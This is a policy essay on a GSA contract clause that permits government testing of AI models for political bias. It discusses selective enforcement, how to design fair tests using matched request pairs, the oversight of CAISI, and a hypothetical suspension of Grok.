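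Officials could abuse even a fair test by applying it only to suppliers they disfavor. Suppose every model makes an objectionable political remark once in 500 answers. An official who checks 5,000 answers from a disfavored supplier will find about ten such remarks, can quote them accurately in a letter suspending its product, and will find none from a favored supplier whose answers go unchecked. GSA's clause permits this because it gives the government a right to test without requiring it to test all suppliers equally. The clause is so new that there is little record of how agencies use this right.

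A fair test would apply to every supplier on the same schedule. Evaluators could give each model 500 pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for a tax cut and a speech against it. If a model refused 30 requests from one side and six from the other, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. Evaluators could also measure "unsolicited" opinions fairly easily by giving each model 1,000 routine tasks with no political content and counting the opinions in its answers. Reviewers from both parties could judge the answers, and the agency could act only on problems that both sides identified.

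The independence of the people running such tests also matters. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) adds that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. White House supervision can be proper, since voters elect the president but not CAISI's staff. But informal instructions may leave no record, so Congress and the public could not tell whether a request concerned a real danger or a company the president disliked.

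Under the clause, a Democratic administration could suspend xAI's Grok across the government by citing its biased or offensive outputs as unsolicited ideological content. Rozenshtein quotes a description of Grok as having a "documented history of biased, misleading, antisemitic, and harmful outputs". Conservatives who trust today's officials with that discretion would probably want a narrower definition of such content before another party takes power.

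People who disagree about politics can use the same test to check whether a model treats matched requests differently, because that is a question of fact. But which subjects count as ideological depends partly on who has the authority to decide. If a model mentions climate change unprompted in a flood-planning document, an agency might regard that as relevant science or as ideology. The agency should have to publish its rule before the test, so that a supplier can challenge the rule before losing a contract.
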